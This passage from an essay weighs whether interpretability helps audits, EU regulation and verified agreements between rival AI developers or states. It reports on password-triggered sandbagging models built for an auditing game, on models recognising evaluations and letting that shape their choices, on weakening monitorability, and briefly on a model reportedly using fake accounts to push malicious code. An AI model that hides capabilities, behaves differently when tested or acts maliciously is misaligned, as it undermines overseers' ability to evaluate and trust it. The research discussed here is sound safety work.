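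This pattern fits Hubinger's argument, since examining a model's internals worked better than questioning it, but only when the model's own account was missing or false. The gains were small, though, and the models were tiny by current standards and followed simple rules. Zhong and colleagues take the poor results of most internal methods as a warning, because a real audit would be harder.

Researchers at AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested a different kind of concealment, called sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless they received a password. The other three were harmless but had odd behaviours meant to mislead investigators.

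The investigating team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and deception probes, and classified one model correctly. The team missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The probes did better than the behavioural methods and correctly flagged a sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as overusing double negatives.

The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

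That failure may matter less to a regulator than to the team. A rule about dangerous capabilities depends on what a model can do, and training can reveal this even if nobody knows whether the model was hiding it. The result supports Hubinger's confidence in capability tests, although training might work less well on a model with its own reasons for sandbagging than on one trained to wait for a password. The result also means that a reliable capability test may require permission to train the model, which few outside auditors can expect.

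### Models that recognise a test

A model with no planted secret can still mislead an auditor if it realises that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute's researchers had anticipated.

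The 96 per cent figure makes good test results harder to interpret, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 changed its behaviour, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises could come from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, the model in AISI's July incident, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of the two explains the improvement.

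Interpretability can help here, because a model may suspect a test without writing its suspicion down. Anthropic gave an AI investigator interpretability tools and had it review transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of them, an AI judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. (AISI's 96 per cent measures something broader, since it includes cases where the model merely considered the possibility.)

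In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic said little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A regulator would need to know whether the model became more careful when it suspected a test. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing the internal activity associated with being tested and repeating the test. They would need white-box access and a way to confirm that they had suppressed the right activity.

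Evaluation awareness weakens evidence of misconduct less than it weakens evidence of safety, and Järviniemi and colleagues think evaluators should take misconduct seriously even if the model knew it was being tested. On that approach, a regulator could still use behavioural tests to keep a model off the market, but would have to be much more cautious about using them to declare one safe.

### What European law requires

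The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on testing. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The article doesn't mention interpretability. Developers can choose to follow the accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter gives examples of suitable methods, including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. Most of these examples test behaviour, much as Segerie recommended.

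Article 92 of the Act gives the European Commission broader powers to evaluate a model itself and to request access through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. Source code reveals little about what a neural network has learned, so a regulator who wanted to inspect the weights would have to rely on the vaguer provision for other technical means.

Outsiders have usually seen much less of a model than its developer has. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* observed in 2025 that external auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator, whose conclusions therefore deserve less confidence. Legal access alone wouldn't be enough. Orgad and colleagues note that people outside the field often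 lack the expertise to use interpretability tools.

Anyone who approves a model also needs some assurance that dangerous behaviour is absent, which is harder to show than its presence. The average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent on the *AuditBench* models that were hardest to investigate, so an audit that found nothing wrong with one of them would have been very weak evidence that it was safe. A search of a model's internals has the same weakness unless the auditor can show that the search would have found the problem.

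For now, regulators have a stronger case for requiring wider access for auditors than for requiring any particular interpretability method. In these experiments, auditors gained most from training a model and prompting it outside the normal chat format. Developers can allow both even if no one can explain how the model works.

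## Would interpretability help rival developers or states trust one another?

The coordination entry on Nanda's list, which his discussion group ranked last, is about fear between competitors. A company that expects its rival to release a system recklessly has a reason to hurry, since by holding back it would lose customers without making anyone much safer. Nanda hoped that interpretability would ease this fear. The same could apply to states, which also worry about losing a military lead.

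### Two rival developers

Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Each has a new model that may be dangerous, and each would rather delay than race. They agree that neither will release a model that deceives its overseers, and that each may inspect the other's model first. For Birch's inspection of Alder to work, the companies need:

1. a way for Birch to examine Alder's weights without being able to steal them
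2. proof that the model Birch inspects is the one Alder will run
3. a method of judging the model that both companies accept
4. an agreed response if the model fails

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so Alder won't hand them over. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, would let the other company test the model without getting the weights. Both companies approve a test program, and the chip runs it on Alder's encrypted model and releases only the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version in which the program reports only a pass or a fail and can't read individual weights at will. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could break the current technology.

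Interpretability makes the access problem harder. Researchers usually discover things inside a model by looking around, forming a guess and looking again. A fixed program that returns a one-word answer protects Alder well, but it suits a list of test questions much better than an open-ended search. Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that effective evaluations may need access to a model's internals. They suggest that inspectors might then have to work inside a data centre that both sides trust.

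Cryptography can prove that Birch has the right model. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the weights and code and signs it, and Birch checks that the model in use has the same fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, so a new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean that Alder has cheated. They propose secure records that would show how much the model had changed. None of this requires interpretability, and Birch can't use interpretability to find out whether Alder is running a second model at a site Birch doesn't know about.

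Interpretability could contribute most to the method of judging the model. Birch can't rely on good behaviour in a test if Alder's model may detect that it is being tested. A reading of the model's internals that reliably revealed deception would be much more reassuring, but nobody can yet provide one that both companies would have to accept.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares this with a problem from a Cold War missile treaty. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart. Arms inspectors can use physical measurements that trained experts on either side can check. The paper argues that mechanistic interpretability is not mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. Alder's experts would also have a motive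 to reject an unwelcome result, and Birch's to believe it. If Alder blamed the tool, the inspection could leave the two companies more suspicious of each other.

The companies would have to negotiate how to respond to a bad result. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings first with a request for clarification, then, if necessary, with a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the computers involved, and partial penalties. Interpretability might help investigators work out why Alder's model misbehaved, but it wouldn't give Birch any power to make Alder stop.

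### If only one developer stops

Suppose the inspection works, Alder's model fails it, and Alder shelves the model. In 2022 Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that auditing a finished model had no "great story for wins". He reasoned that a safe model would have been safe without the audit. When an audit finds that a model is dangerous, the careful developer holds it back, but a less careful developer using the same approach releases something similar.

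Segerie quoted this objection in a footnote to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, among what he called the weaker difficulties with auditing for deception. The footnote also quotes Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Nanda's list, who pointed out that a developer learns little from a failed audit unless it understands what went wrong, because otherwise its next model will probably fail for the same reason.

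Shah had already suggested that Alder could show everyone else what it had found, and that the evidence might give people more time. But he thought this would matter only if people were still unsure about the danger, the evidence convinced most of them, and the extra time made a difference. In the discussion that followed, he agreed with a reader who described more hopeful cases, such as every major lab having the same auditing tools, or other labs taking it seriously when one of them warned that a training method kept producing unsafe models.

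In March 2023 Shah added a note saying that his comment had understated the value of auditing. He argued that if people know a developer audits its models deeply, they may worry less that it will release something risky, and so be less likely to race against it. He had no strong opinion about how this would turn out, but thought it seemed important. Segerie quoted the objection five months later without the note.

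The note describes a benefit for coordination that the objection leaves out. A successful audit may change what Birch does, even though it doesn't change Alder's model. Birch would still need to believe that the audit was genuine, which brings back the problems of access and proof. Birch might also learn that Alder's model was safe and far ahead of its own, and hurry to catch up.

### Is there a sufficient level of coordination?

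Segerie favored governance work and outreach to experts, and cited the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk as his example. The one-sentence statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The statement is good evidence that outreach can make a worry respectable, but much weaker evidence about trust between rivals, because the signatories didn't promise to do anything and their companies went on competing. Birch's chief executive could sign such a statement sincerely without knowing what Alder was training. Still, Alder and Birch would probably have to agree that there was a danger before either would consider an inspection.

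Segerie also made a more ambitious claim: "There is a level of coordination above which we don't die". He thought there was no such level of interpretability. Many of the disasters he had in mind don't involve a deceptive model. He pointed out that people understand how atomic bombs work, and the bombs are still dangerous. He added that being able to read a psychopath's mind wouldn't make anyone safe, and that the first step would be to lock him up. In his later review, he gave the claim about coordination a probability above 90 per cent.

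Segerie is surely right that interpretability isn't sufficient. A company could understand its model perfectly and still release it, or sell it to someone who planned to misuse it. His claim that coordination would be sufficient is close to true by definition, because if everyone able to build a catastrophic system agrees not to and keeps to that, nobody builds one. But a researcher can't learn from it how far away that level of coordination is, or how much closer her work would bring it.

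Keeping an agreement may also be partly a technical problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that whether an agreement between states is politically feasible can depend on whether they can verify it. If the only adequate check required interpretability, then so would the level of coordination Segerie considers sufficient, and he couldn't treat coordination and interpretability as competing options.

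Whether verification requires interpretability depends on what the parties have promised. Inspectors can enforce a ban on very large training runs by finding out what the chips are doing. Checking a promise to release only honest models, like the one between Alder and Birch, requires judging the models themselves. Segerie wanted to slow AI development, wait "a couple of decades" and then reconsider. His plan is much closer to the ban, so it makes sense that he saw little need for interpretability. But eventually deciding whether it was safe to resume would require a way to judge models.

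### What verification proposals rely on

Researchers who design checks for international agreements mostly start with hardware. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track AI chips because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also proposes visits to chip factories, and cites a nuclear treaty that let inspectors count the warheads on deployed missiles.

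One of Scher and Thiergart's favoured methods limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data freely with each other but have a very slow connection to the outside. The connection is fast enough to send text answers to users, but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run spread over many sites. Inspectors would need to see the equipment, but not the developer's code.

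Baker and colleagues, whose working paper comes from the research organisation RAND, want states to establish both that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. They describe six largely independent ways of checking:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
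- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

States could begin with whistleblowers and interviews, which don't depend on new technology. Hardware methods can probably be evaded until researchers improve them substantially.

All six establish which models, data and code a developer used, so that the parties can run whatever tests their agreement calls for. None of them examines what a model has learned. Baker and colleagues note that even a perfect set of tests would be of little use if inspectors couldn't run it confidentially or didn't know about hidden models. An interpretability tool could be one of these tests, but it would have the same limitation.

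*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows what an agreement might achieve without judging a model's intentions. Its draft treaty would let people keep using AI chips under monitoring. The technology for remote monitoring is immature, so verification would probably require keeping inspectors on site continuously or leaving the chips switched off until the technology is ready.

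The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board has a broader idea of verification. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the board's brief covers how developers train a system, what the system can do and whether they have tested its safety properly. An inspector could confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests without knowing whether those tests would catch a deceptive model.

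Agreements about how models behave are the hardest to check. Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on current evaluations for this, because the tests can't establish what a model is inclined to do and a developer might tamper with them. Interpretability might provide a better way to judge models, which would be most valuable for these agreements. But states could verify limits on computing power sooner than they could verify promises about a model's character, which favours Segerie's view that coordination needn't wait for interpretability.

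The hardware route is far from finished. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) cites more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. AI has nothing comparable, and Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the approaches they describe need years of research.

### Ngo's reply and Segerie's own choice

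That long research programme counts against Ngo's complaint that most coordination research is shallow and short-term. The complaint applies quite well to an open letter but much less to tamper-proof chips and trusted data centres, because engineers would be building those for agreements that nobody has signed yet.

Segerie answered Ngo by appealing to urgency rather than making this reply. He wrote that catastrophic risks might arrive soon, and that he would be happy to put more into alignment once people could be sure of avoiding disasters from misuse and gross negligence. He admitted that he hadn't made the positive case for coordination and doubted that he was the best person to write it.

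In his review of *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie presented CeSIA as his attempt to build the safety culture he had called for. He was "very confident" that this work reduced risk much more than his earlier work, but he gave no results to support the comparison. He also wanted clear definitions of red lines (limits that AI developers must not cross) for company safety policies and the EU's code of practice.

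The results of governance work can be uncertain, even when Segerie rates the work highly. He called SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, probably the best attempt of 2024 at reducing risk, but the state's governor vetoed it that September.
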